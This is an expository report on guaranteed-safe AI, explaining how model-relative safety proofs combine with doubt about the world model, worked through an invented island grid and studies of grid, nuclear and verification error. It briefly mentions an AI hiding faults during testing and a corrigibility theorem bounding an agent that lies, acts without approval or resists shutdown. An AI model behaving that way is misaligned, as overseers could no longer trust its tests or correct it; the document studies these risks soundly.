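# Quantifying world-model error in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

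## What guaranteed-safe AI promises and what its proofs leave out

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with a mathematical proof, or a proven numerical bound, that they will not cause specified kinds of harm. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and 14 co-authors. They took the ambition from older branches of engineering. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges apparently collapsed within ten years. A civil engineer today can estimate a small, well-calibrated probability that a particular bridge will fall under a stated load, and the paper's authors want similar numbers for AI.

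Ammann argues that testing alone cannot provide safety guarantees, because nobody can test every case. An AI system might hide its faults during testing, and a powerful one will change its surroundings until it meets situations that no tester thought of. The proposals therefore describe the world mathematically, then prove properties that hold in every case the description allows.

Guaranteed-safe AI needs three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of harm. A verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and it produces checkable evidence called a certificate. The AI system itself can remain a black box. It proposes an action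 or a policy (a rule for choosing actions), which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The world model is separate from any picture of its surroundings that a neural network may have formed in training, and ideally people can read and criticise it.

### A small grid with a certificate

Suppose an AI controller runs the electricity grid on an island with a diesel plant, a wind farm, rooftop solar panels and a large battery. It adjusts the plant and the battery from second to second so that supply matches demand. The world model consists of equations for the generators, lines and loads, with probabilities for wind, demand and equipment failure. The safety specification is that the controller causes a blackout with probability at most 1 in 10,000 a year. The verifier uses the controller's policy and the world model to derive a bound on that probability, and the certificate lets a regulator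 check the derivation without trusting the person or AI that found it.

The island is invented, but people in the field have this use in mind. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), includes energy grid balancing among its possible demonstrations. When the podcast's host asked what a guarantee might look like, Goldhaber also gave power infrastructure as an example and suggested a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the specification.

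ARIA funds tools for people and AI systems to write world models and check certificates. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want computer hardware that runs only programs with a proof that they obey the rules. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues (2025) propose a guardrail that bounds the probability of harm at run time while allowing for several hypotheses about how the world works.

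The guarantees that all of them can prove are model-relative, meaning they hold if the world behaves as the world model describes. Nora Ammann, ARIA's programme director, acknowledges this in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, which describes planning tools whose recommendations carry "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". Tegmark and Omohundro claim more. They correctly point out that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, which is a good reason to accept a checked proof even from an AI that nobody trusts. But they also hold that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". That is nearly right for a piece of software, since the program text is most of what there is to model. The island's grid is harder to model precisely because it also includes worn relays, weather, and people who all switch on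 their ovens at six.

### The formal definition

Appendix A of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines the three components in symbols. In outline, a world model $M$ takes what has happened so far and what the AI system does, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may follow. A safety specification $S$ takes a policy $\pi$ and a world model and returns a number $S(\pi, M)$ between 0 and 1, which the verifier estimates.

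For the island, let $B$ be the event that the controller causes a blackout within the year, and let $M_\pi$ be the set of distributions over whole years that the model allows when the controller follows $\pi$. One natural choice of $S$ is the highest probability of $B$ anywhere in that set. The certificate then establishes that

$$S(\pi, M) = \sup_{P \in M_\pi} P(B) \le \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one because it has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Wind is an example of probabilistic uncertainty. If the island has twenty years of wind records, an engineer can say that output drops by half within an hour on about 3% of days, and one distribution is enough to represent what is known.

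The rooftop solar panels are harder to model. Each feeds the grid through an inverter, an electronic converter, and some inverters disconnect themselves when the voltage dips. Suppose nobody has recorded their settings, and the engineers will say only that the share that disconnects is between 0 and 30%. This is Knightian uncertainty, a set of possibilities with no probabilities over them. Each share gives a different probability distribution over what happens during the year, and together these distributions form a credal set, which is used when nobody can justify choosing a single distribution. Say the risk of a blackout is 2 in 100,000 if no inverters disconnect and rises steadily to 9 in 100,000 if 30% do. The certificate is still granted, because even the worst case is below the limit of 10 in 100,000. An engineer who treated every share as equally likely would report the average risk,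 5.5 in 100,000, but would have no evidence for those probabilities.

If the true share is 50%, the proof is still valid and the certificate still passes its check, but neither applies to the island.

Under the controller, the real grid follows some distribution $P^*$. The islanders care whether $P^*(B) \le 1/10{,}000$, which follows from the certificate if $P^*$ is in $M_\pi$. The definition does not require $P^*$ to be in $M_\pi$, and it has no term for the chance that $P^*$ is not.

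The paper insists that a world model should represent uncertainty about itself, and Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that in complex domains the aim cannot be to get the model exactly right, so it has to be somewhat conservative. ARIA wants its theory teams to "soundly over approximate" the domains they model, which means making the set of modelled behaviours wide enough to include everything the real system might do. This is good practice, and a certificate that holds over a wider set is worth more. But any uncertainty that the engineers write into $M$ becomes part of $M$, so they have to judge from outside the formalism whether the set is wide enough.

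### Levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Higher levels should justify more confidence and are usually harder to reach. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to the island.

| Level | World model | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; the assumptions are implicit in the AI system or its training data | A controller that learned from old grid logs |
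| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the grid's next minute |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to human-made models | A generator that gives due weight to the textbook equations |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations that power engineers have read line by line |
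| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Generator equations with a proof that leads back to electromagnetism |
| 5 | No particular model; the specification has to hold in all possible worlds | A limit on the controller's own commands, whatever the grid does |

Level 5 avoids model error entirely because its guarantees must hold in every possible world, but this rules out the specification that anyone wanted. No controller can keep the lights on in every possible world. It can be guaranteed never to send the diesel plant a command above some limit, because that depends only on the controller.

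Level 4 does not fully avoid world-model error, because the laws of physics determine how an inverter behaves given its settings, but not what those settings are or how many inverters the islanders have bought.

The paper has a separate scale for verifiers. Testing ranks low on it, even when a machine generates the tests. Strong guarantees require a theorem that backs the verifier's output. The weakest is a proof that the estimate converges on the right value given enough data or computation, followed by a proven bound on the probability of failure, and then a full proof that the system meets the specification. The two scales are independent, so a verifier of the highest grade can prove a correct bound about a level 1 simulator that bears little resemblance to any grid.

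### Three places for an error

A blackout on the certified island could trace back to a mistake in the proof, in the specification or in the world model.

Mistakes in the proof are the best-controlled source of error. A small program can check a very long proof, so people need to trust only the checker and its axioms, even if the AI that found the proof is unreliable. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions as proof search grows, and wants human auditors to focus on those.

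A specification is wrong if it permits something that people would reject. If planned disconnections do not count as blackouts, the controller can meet its bound by cutting off the same village every time supply runs short. The specification must also define "cause" carefully. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to a do-nothing counterfactual, which excludes damage from a storm that would have felled the lines anyway. The world model then has to describe the year that would have happened without the controller, which nobody can observe.

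Model error is any difference between the world model and the world. It can also affect the specification, because people usually write the specification in terms the model defines. If the island's equations have no variable for the temperature of a transformer, no specification written in terms of those equations can forbid overheating one. The discussion below is about the world model and assumes that the proof and the specification are sound.

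The blackout of August 10, 1996 is a well-documented case of such an error. The grid of western North America broke into four pieces, affecting 7.49 million customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) ran the recorded sequence of events through the standard model, which used data supplied by the individual utilities. The simulation produced small oscillations that died away, whereas the recorded oscillations grew until the main link between Oregon and California disconnected. Planners had relied on models of this kind. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) compares what happened with their prediction for the pre-blackout conditions, which was that the oscillation would die away. A verifier using the standard model could have produced a valid proof that the grid would withstand the disturbance.

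The errors were in how the model represented equipment and loads, not in its physics. The standard model assumed that a long direct-current line carried constant power, so Kosterev and colleagues had to add a detailed description of the line and its controls. They added the automatic signals for raising generation at three large dams, which such simulations usually left out. They removed the speed governors of large steam turbines from the model, since the real turbines may take minutes to respond, and corrected the voltage controls at several plants. The simulated grid was still more stable than the recorded one, so they changed the loads to reflect air conditioning in the cities and irrigation pumps in the countryside on a Saturday in August.

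With these changes, the model matched the recording well. Just before the break-up, the recorded oscillation had a damping of −7.62% (negative damping means the swings are growing), and the revised model gave −6.35%. But the engineers had adjusted the model to fit the same event they then tested it on, so the match is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the next disturbance. They said the utilities would have to keep improving their models, and the utilities adopted the changes on an interim basis.

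The 1996 model would not have rated badly on the table's scale. Engineers had built it from components that other engineers could inspect, which meets most of the requirements for level 3, though it was not probabilistic and nobody had audited it for certification. Better computers have not solved the problem since then. NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued a *Level 3 Alert* (2025) about solar plants, batteries and other equipment that connects through inverters. Since 2016 NERC has analysed major events in which a total of more than 15,000 megawatts of generation unexpectedly dropped off. Planners had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies. The island's unknown inverter settings pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

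### When a wrong model is good enough

Every world model differs from the world somewhere, but the size of its error alone is not enough to tell whether it evaluates actions correctly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this for error measured by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which ranges from 0 to 1. An arbitrarily small error in a model's step-by-step predictions can reverse which of two actions looks better, and an error of 1, the largest possible, can leave the value of every policy exactly right.

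The theorem is about comparing actions, but the same holds for safety bounds, as the island example shows. A blackout risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1.1 in 100 million per hour. If the certified bound is tight and the world model underestimates the hourly risk by 1 in 100 million, hardly any measure of predictive accuracy would register the error. But over the 8,760 hours of a year, the true risk is nearly 1.9 in 10,000, so the certified bound is false. Conversely, a model that always predicts the wrong pattern of cloud but gets the total solar output right has a total variation distance of 1 from the truth, yet can still give exactly the right blackout probability.

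The world model therefore needs to be adequate, which means that its errors are too small, or of the wrong kind, to make the certified safety bound false in the world. Adequacy depends on the specification and the margin as well as the model. If the verifier had proved a bound of 1 in 100,000 where the specification required 1 in 10,000, the island would have stayed within its limit despite the same hourly error. The model doubt is the probability that the world model is inadequate, however it is obtained. For the island, it is the probability that the true risk of a blackout is above 1 in 10,000 a year even though the proof is correct.

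## How model doubt enters the total risk

Suppose the verifier proves that the controller causes a blackout with probability at most 1 in 1,000,000 a year, a stricter bound than the island asked for. The engineers who wrote the world model think there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is inadequate. The islanders want one number that accounts for both.

Let $A$ be the event that the world model is adequate, so that the certified bound is true in the world, and let $B$ again be a blackout within the year. The probability of a blackout splits into two parts:

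$$P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

Call the certified bound $y$ and the model doubt $x$. If the model is adequate, the risk is at most $y$. If it is inadequate, the proof is no help, and the only safe assumption is that the risk could be as high as 1. The total is therefore at most

$$P(B) \le y(1-x) + x = x + y - xy.$$

For the island, the total risk is 0.01000099, or about 1 in 100. That is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the certified bound was a hundredth of the limit. The total can't be smaller than the larger of $x$ and $y$. Proving a bound of 1 in a trillion would lower the total by less than 1 in a million. To bring the total down to 1 in 10,000, the engineers would have to cut their doubt to just under 1 in 10,000.

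The total is a degree of belief because, although the bound $y$ describes chance in the world, $x$ describes what the engineers believe about their model. It therefore can't be measured as a frequency from the island's records. A regulator who trusts the model less will get a higher total from the same certificate.

### The software at Sizewell B

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues had a British nuclear power station in mind when they derived this inequality in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In the early 1990s, the main protection software of the Sizewell B reactor was supposed to fail at most 1 in 10,000 of the times the reactor needed it. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system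 stood behind the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. At one stage people seem to have reasoned that, because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when an expert can treat a failure probability as certain. Their expert states only that, with confidence $1-x$, the probability of failure is below $y$. The most pessimistic distribution of belief that fits this statement puts probability $1-x$ on a failure probability of exactly $y$, and the remaining $x$ on a system that always fails. Its average is $x + y - xy$. An expert who wants to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain must therefore be 99.91% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. That is a lot to ask, and Bishop and colleagues judged the result too conservative to be useful on its own.

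The formula becomes more useful once the system has run for a while. The pessimistic distribution includes the possibility that the system always fails, and a single success rules that out. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000. Before any operation, the expert can claim only a failure probability of about 1 in 95, but after 50 demands without a failure, this falls to about 1 in 1,700. If the formula is applied to the island with each year as one demand, about 37 years without a blackout would bring the total risk below 1 in 10,000, provided the years are alike. The islanders would have to live with the higher risk while they collected the evidence, which is tolerable for blackouts but not for a harm that nobody could recover from.

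### How much harm a wrong model would do

The inequality assumes that harm is certain if the model is inadequate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the same equation but replace that certainty with an estimated probability. Their test case is the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, a risk that physicists had estimated to be very small. They imagine a report that gives the risk of some catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

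Let $z$ be the probability of a blackout if the island's model is inadequate. The total risk is then at most $y(1-x) + xz$. If $z$ is 1 in 1,000, the island's risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, well inside the limit. If $z$ is 1 in 10, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, well outside it. The controller passes only if $z$ is below about 1 in 100, and the proof does not constrain $z$ either.

An engineer might estimate $z$ from how often the grid failed before the controller was installed. That would be a poor guide if the controller was chosen for its high score in the world model, because searching for high scores tends to select policies whose risks the model underestimates. Ord and colleagues call $z$ the hardest term to estimate. In an illustration for the Large Hadron Collider, they assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed and set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The chance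 of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no grounds for assuming it was that low.

They also answer the objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. That is true in general, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the truth to be lower. Another objection is that the exercise is hopeless because some doubt will always remain. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. On the island, another team could build another world model, and the verifier could check the controller against both. If each model independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being inadequate, the chance that both are inadequate is 1 in 10,000. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because teams with the same training tend to leave out the same things, just as grid simulations before the 1996 blackout usually left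 out the dam signals.

### Errors that add up over time

The guaranteed-safe literature has its own version of this calculation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Part of their reply is that a guarantee can take doubt about the model into account, and footnote 8 gives what they call a very simple example. A policy has to meet its specification over $n$ steps, and there is some reason to think that the chance of an error in the world model is no more than $\varepsilon$ at each step. If someone proves that the policy meets the specification relative to the model, it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

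$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This is the inequality again with $y = 0$, because the proof leaves no risk inside the model, and with $x = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

Small errors add up quickly. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and a million steps, the guarantee is about 0.37. A guarantee of 0.999 over the same million steps requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a billion. If the island's controller acts once a second, a million steps take less than twelve days. A year has about 31.5 million steps, so keeping the risk from model error below 1 in 10,000 for the year would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 3 in a trillion.

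The formula also depends on what "per step" means. The probability that the model is right at every step is a product:

$$P(\text{right throughout}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{right at step } k \mid \text{right at steps } 1,\dots,k-1).$$

The formula $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ requires $\varepsilon$ to bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right at all earlier steps. Bounding the overall chance of an error at each step is not enough. If a fault is sure to occur exactly once in a million seconds, and is equally likely to occur at any of them, the chance of an error in any given second is one in a million. The chance of getting through all million seconds without an error is zero, but the formula would give about 0.37. The longer the fault has not occurred, the more likely it is to occur in the next second, and by the last second it is certain. Without the condition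 on earlier steps, one can conclude only that the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-n\varepsilon$. For an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion over a million steps, the two formulas agree to six decimal places.

Multiplying can also be far too pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues warn against taking a conservative failure probability for one demand and raising its complement to the power $m$ to get the chance of surviving $m$ demands. Suppose the island's 1 in 100 doubt is entirely about the inverter settings, which stay the same from year to year. Multiplying 0.99 by itself for a century gives 0.37, but this treats the settings as if they were drawn again each year. Because they are fixed, they are either within the modelled range for the whole century or outside it throughout, so the chance of a century without blackouts is at least about 0.99.

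Dalrymple and colleagues do not explain where $\varepsilon$ comes from, but they give two more replies to the complexity objection. The first is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger people would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be right, but an accurate model somewhere inside an AI system does not provide an error rate for the auditable model in the certificate. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a world model, and it makes $\varepsilon$ easier to discuss, but it does not reduce $\varepsilon$.

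### What counts as wrong

Footnote 8 leaves open what it means for a model to be "wrong" at a step. If it means "not exactly true", the probability is 1, since no grid model includes every physical detail. The model doubt is then also 1, and the inequality gives the useless result that the total risk is at most 1. A single observation also cannot show that a probabilistic model is wrong. If the model gives a 3% chance that wind output halves within the hour, and it does halve, the model may still be good.

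Ord and colleagues avoid this by asking whether a model is adequate instead of whether it is correct. They define a model as adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the required precision. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for calculating electron orbitals. A climate model that gives only global averages may answer some questions, but it is inadequate for predicting how emissions will affect people's lives, which depends on local temperature and rainfall. For a guaranteed-safe system, the relevant feature is the one in the specification. The island's model can be wrong about the squirrels as long as the true risk of a blackout stays within the certified bound.

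The inequality requires only that the model be adequate, so the model can contain errors as long as they do no damage. But adequacy applies to one combination of model, policy and bound. A new controller may run the battery harder and take the grid into conditions where the equations are inaccurate, so the engineers need a new $x$ even though the model has not changed. The proof and the model can provide reasons for a low $x$, but somebody has to judge how strong those reasons are.

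The other way to make sense of "wrong" is to measure the distance between the model and the world. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a theorem that turns such a distance into a bound on risk. (Alessandro Abate is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.) They consider systems that move from state to state at random. Two states match to within $\varepsilon$ if they look the same from outside and, for any set of states that one may enter next, the other enters matching states with at least the same probability minus $\varepsilon$. The matching states must match to within $\varepsilon$ in turn, and so on. If the starting states of two systems match in this way, the probability of any event that observers can define over $k$ steps differs between the systems by at most

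$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

This has the same form as footnote 8, but $\varepsilon$ is now a difference between two sets of probabilities, so the model can be false in every detail and still have a small $\varepsilon$. A certified bound of $y$ over $k$ steps becomes a bound of $y + 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ in the world. Bian and Abate also prove that this formula can't be improved in general. If one system never fails and another fails with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step until it has failed once, their failure probabilities after $k$ steps differ by exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$.

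The choice of distance matters. Earlier papers, including some that Abate co-wrote, used a similar-looking definition that compares probabilities only for sets that contain every match of every member. Bian and Abate show that under this definition two systems can count as close, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, even though after two steps one has certainly reached a given state and the other certainly has not. Their example uses a long chain of states in which each is nearly the same as its neighbour but the two ends are opposites. Because the definition treats the whole chain as one set, it misses the difference between the ends.

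A small distance covers every event over the period, so engineers can reuse it when the specification changes. But it is a much stricter requirement than adequacy. Bian and Abate give an example of two states that produce identical observable behaviour but do not match for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. A model could fail the distance test that badly and still give the right risk of a blackout. This is consistent with the finding in *Dual-Frontier* that a model with the largest possible error can give the correct value for every policy.

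Bian and Abate could compute the distance $\varepsilon$ between their two systems because both were sets of equations. Their example is the weather at an imaginary island resort. They start with a model in which humidity varies continuously, then divide the humidity scale into 1,000 bands and calculate a probability of 0.365437 for two rainy days in a row within the next three. Their theorem guarantees that this is within 0.003 of the original model's answer, which is 0.365845. Nobody has the equations of a real island, so engineers can only try to estimate the distance from data. Their estimate may be wrong, so $x$ is needed again, this time as the probability that the true distance is greater than the $\varepsilon$ they used.

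### Theorems that start from an error bound

Safety theorems often contain a term for model error whose value the reader has to supply. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, is a clear case. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights ensure that the task cannot outweigh the safety objectives. In a single round of interaction, the probability that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself down unasked, lies or does something irreversible is at most

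$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible, and $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. If the three gaps that make up $C$ each equal 1, then $C$ is 3, and even with perfect planning, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ must be below about 1 in 12,000 to keep the probability of failure under 1 in 1,000.

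$\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest difference between the objectives the agent has learned and the ones its designers intended, so despite its label, it is closer in guaranteed-safe terms to an error in the specification than to one in the world model. But it enters the theorem in the same way as footnote 8's $\varepsilon$, as a quantity that the proof assumes somebody has already bounded. That bound must hold over every possible history. Nayebi's abstract refers to objectives learned to a given mean-squared error. Developers can measure that kind of error on test data, but the average can be small even when the error in some rare situation is very large. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalization.

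### Cheap proofs and expensive models

In 2008, Ord and colleagues split the probability that an argument is sound into three factors: that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. Mistakes in calculation were then a large part of the doubt about any risk assessment. Citing hospitals, where staff got about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, they suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation was not unreasonable for risk analysts. One safety argument for an American particle accelerator had about 30 steps. An error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, compared with a claimed risk of less than 2 in a billion a year.

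Proof checkers have nearly removed this source of doubt, and AI can now write proofs for them cheaply. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. In a smaller experiment, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize a well-known theorem about sums of three primes.

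A month later the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem the work uncovered in a published argument for one of the component theorems. Human review had missed the problem, and they avoided it by taking a different route.

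A verifier for an island grid would need different proofs, but they probably wouldn't stay difficult to produce for long. Ord and colleagues' other two factors have not become easier to assess in the same way. Their example of a model failure is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A proof checker would have accepted a correct calculation from that model.

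For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem the agents had proved was the same as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's main community library. The program could compare the two because both are formal text. No program can compare a world model with an island in this way, because the island is not formal text.

When proofs take little effort to produce, engineers can still use them to lower the model doubt indirectly, by covering more possibilities instead of tightening the bound. Suppose the certificate of 1 in 1,000,000 assumes that at most 30% of the island's inverters disconnect when the voltage dips. The verifier might instead prove a weaker bound of 5 in 100,000 that holds for any share up to 60%. If the wider range cuts the model doubt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the bound on total risk falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 950, even though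 the certified bound is fifty times higher. How far the doubt falls depends on how the inverters behave, which the engineers would have to investigate.

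## Estimating model error from data

The most direct way to bound model error is to observe the real system. Engineers count how often each action in each state leads the island's grid to each next state, turn the counts into ranges of plausible probabilities, and have the verifier test the controller against the worst probabilities in those ranges. The resulting bound has a confidence level, which is the long-run share of cases in which the procedure gives a true bound, if its assumptions hold.

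*Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), an outline of the research area from which ARIA's Safeguarded AI grew, already lists a paper on this method among its sources. It also objects that AI benchmarks rest on statistical assumptions "only sound in the hypothetical limit of infinite-size test sets". This criticism is too harsh for the bounds below, which hold for any number of samples. However, they do require the samples to resemble the situations the system will meet, which even an infinite test set would not ensure.

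### From counts to a worst case

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with an interval.

Suppose the engineers class each hour on the island as normal, strained or blackout. A normal hour may lead to a strained one, and a strained hour leads either back to normal or to a blackout. They have about eleven and a half years of records. Of the 100,000 normal hours, 1,000 led to strain, and none of the 1,000 strained hours led to a blackout. The engineers want 99% confidence that both upper bounds are true. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so they allow each a 0.5% chance of failure. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*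 (2026) likewise divides the allowed chance of failure evenly among all the uncertain transitions in a model.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. If an event happened in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true probability is at most

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson method is more exact. Its upper bound is the largest event probability at which a count as low as the observed one still has a probability of at least $\delta$. For an event that never occurs in 1,000 trials, with $\delta = 0.005$, the upper bound is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.005$.

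| | Recorded | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to strained, upper bound | 1,000 of 100,000 hours | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Strained to blackout, upper bound | 0 of 1,000 hours | 5.1% | 0.53% |
| Worst-case blackout risk over a day that starts normal | | 1.8% | 0.13% |

The verifier computes the last row by working backwards from the end of the day. For each hour and state, it assigns the riskiest next states as much probability as the intervals allow. Without the intervals, the estimated risk would be zero, because nobody has observed a blackout.

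The statistical method matters a lot here because the dangerous transition is rare. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft found in *What Are the Odds?* (2024) that most verification work used Hoeffding's inequality, although Clopper–Pearson gives narrower intervals near 0 and 1. They cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude by combining better intervals with shortcuts based on a model's structure. But even the better bound in the table is far above 1 in 10,000 a year.

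### A drone of uncertain mass

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Dalrymple's list, designs controllers for systems with continuous states, such as a drone with a position and a speed. Wind pushes the drone at random, and the drone's mass is known only to be between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Badings and colleagues have samples of the wind but no probabilities for the mass, so they treat the mass as Knightian uncertainty.

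They divide the possible positions and speeds into regions, each of which becomes a state. For each action and each wind sample, they compute a box containing every place the drone could end up for any mass in the range. They then count the boxes that lie wholly inside a given region and the boxes that at least touch it. Hoeffding's inequality turns the first count into a lower bound on the probability of entering the region and the second into an upper bound. With $L$ regions, $M$ actions and a chance $\beta$ of error in each bound, all the intervals are right with probability at least $1-2\beta LM$. If they are, the controller with the best worst-case performance in the interval model will perform at least that well on the drone's equations.

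In the drone benchmark, the controller had to move the drone to position 8 or beyond within 12 time steps while keeping its speed below 10. The model had 480 regions and used 20,000 noise samples, and each run took about three seconds. Badings and colleagues then simulated the drone with different masses and counted a controller as unsafe if its success rate fell below its certified bound. None of their controllers was unsafe at any mass in the range or somewhat outside it. When a version of the method assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg, 6% of its controllers were unsafe at the ends of the range.

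The second benchmark was temperature control in a five-room building whose radiators had uncertain power. The largest model of a single room had 7,003 states and 82 million transitions, and took eight minutes. The third benchmark was a simulated patient under anaesthesia, modelled with three uncertain bodily parameters and 8,000 regions. The method could not find a safe controller for this patient if the drug concentration in one part of the body started above about 8.

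These experiments show that ignoring uncertainty about a parameter can make a certificate false, but they are weaker evidence about estimating model error from data. For the drone, Badings and colleagues set the random noise almost to zero to isolate the effect of the mass, and they chose the range of masses themselves. They tested the controllers on the same family of equations they had used for the certificates. The guarantee would not cover a real drone with a mass of 2 kg or a bent propeller.

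### The simulation lemma

With 20,000 samples and a confidence of 99% or more, Hoeffding's inequality adds at least 0.01 to each upper bound. That may be tolerable over 12 steps, but the errors add up over longer periods.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the total. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the real and modelled distributions of the next state. Start the model and the world in the same state. After one step the two distributions share at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their probability. Each further step preserves at least $1-\varepsilon$ of what they still share, so after $T$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. If blackout is a state that the model never leaves, the real and modelled probabilities of a blackout within $T$ steps differ by at most

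$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon.$$

This is the same form that Bian and Abate found for their distance between systems.

The argument from overlap comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Older proofs added a new error at every step, even after the errors already totaled a probability of 1. If a system earns up to 1 point per step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before, no policy can score more than 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the original lemma allows the model's score to be wrong by 495 points, and Lobel and Parr's version allows 83. They prove that their bound cannot be improved in general. For the small errors that a safety guarantee needs, though, the two bounds are nearly equal.

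### The price of a small error

Suppose the engineers can let model error add at most 0.01 to the probability of failure over 1,000 steps. The lemma then allows an error of 0.00001 per step. In the simplest case, each state and action has two possible successors, which leaves one probability to estimate. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

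samples are enough for confidence $1-\delta$. For a confidence of $1-10^{-6}$, this comes to about $7 \times 10^{10}$ samples for every state and action. At one sample a second, a single state and action would take about 2,300 years.

Showing that an event nobody has observed is rare takes much less data. If its probability were 0.00001 or more, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ independent trials would be at most $(1-0.00001)^n$, which falls to one in a million after about 1.4 million trials, or 16 days at one trial per second.

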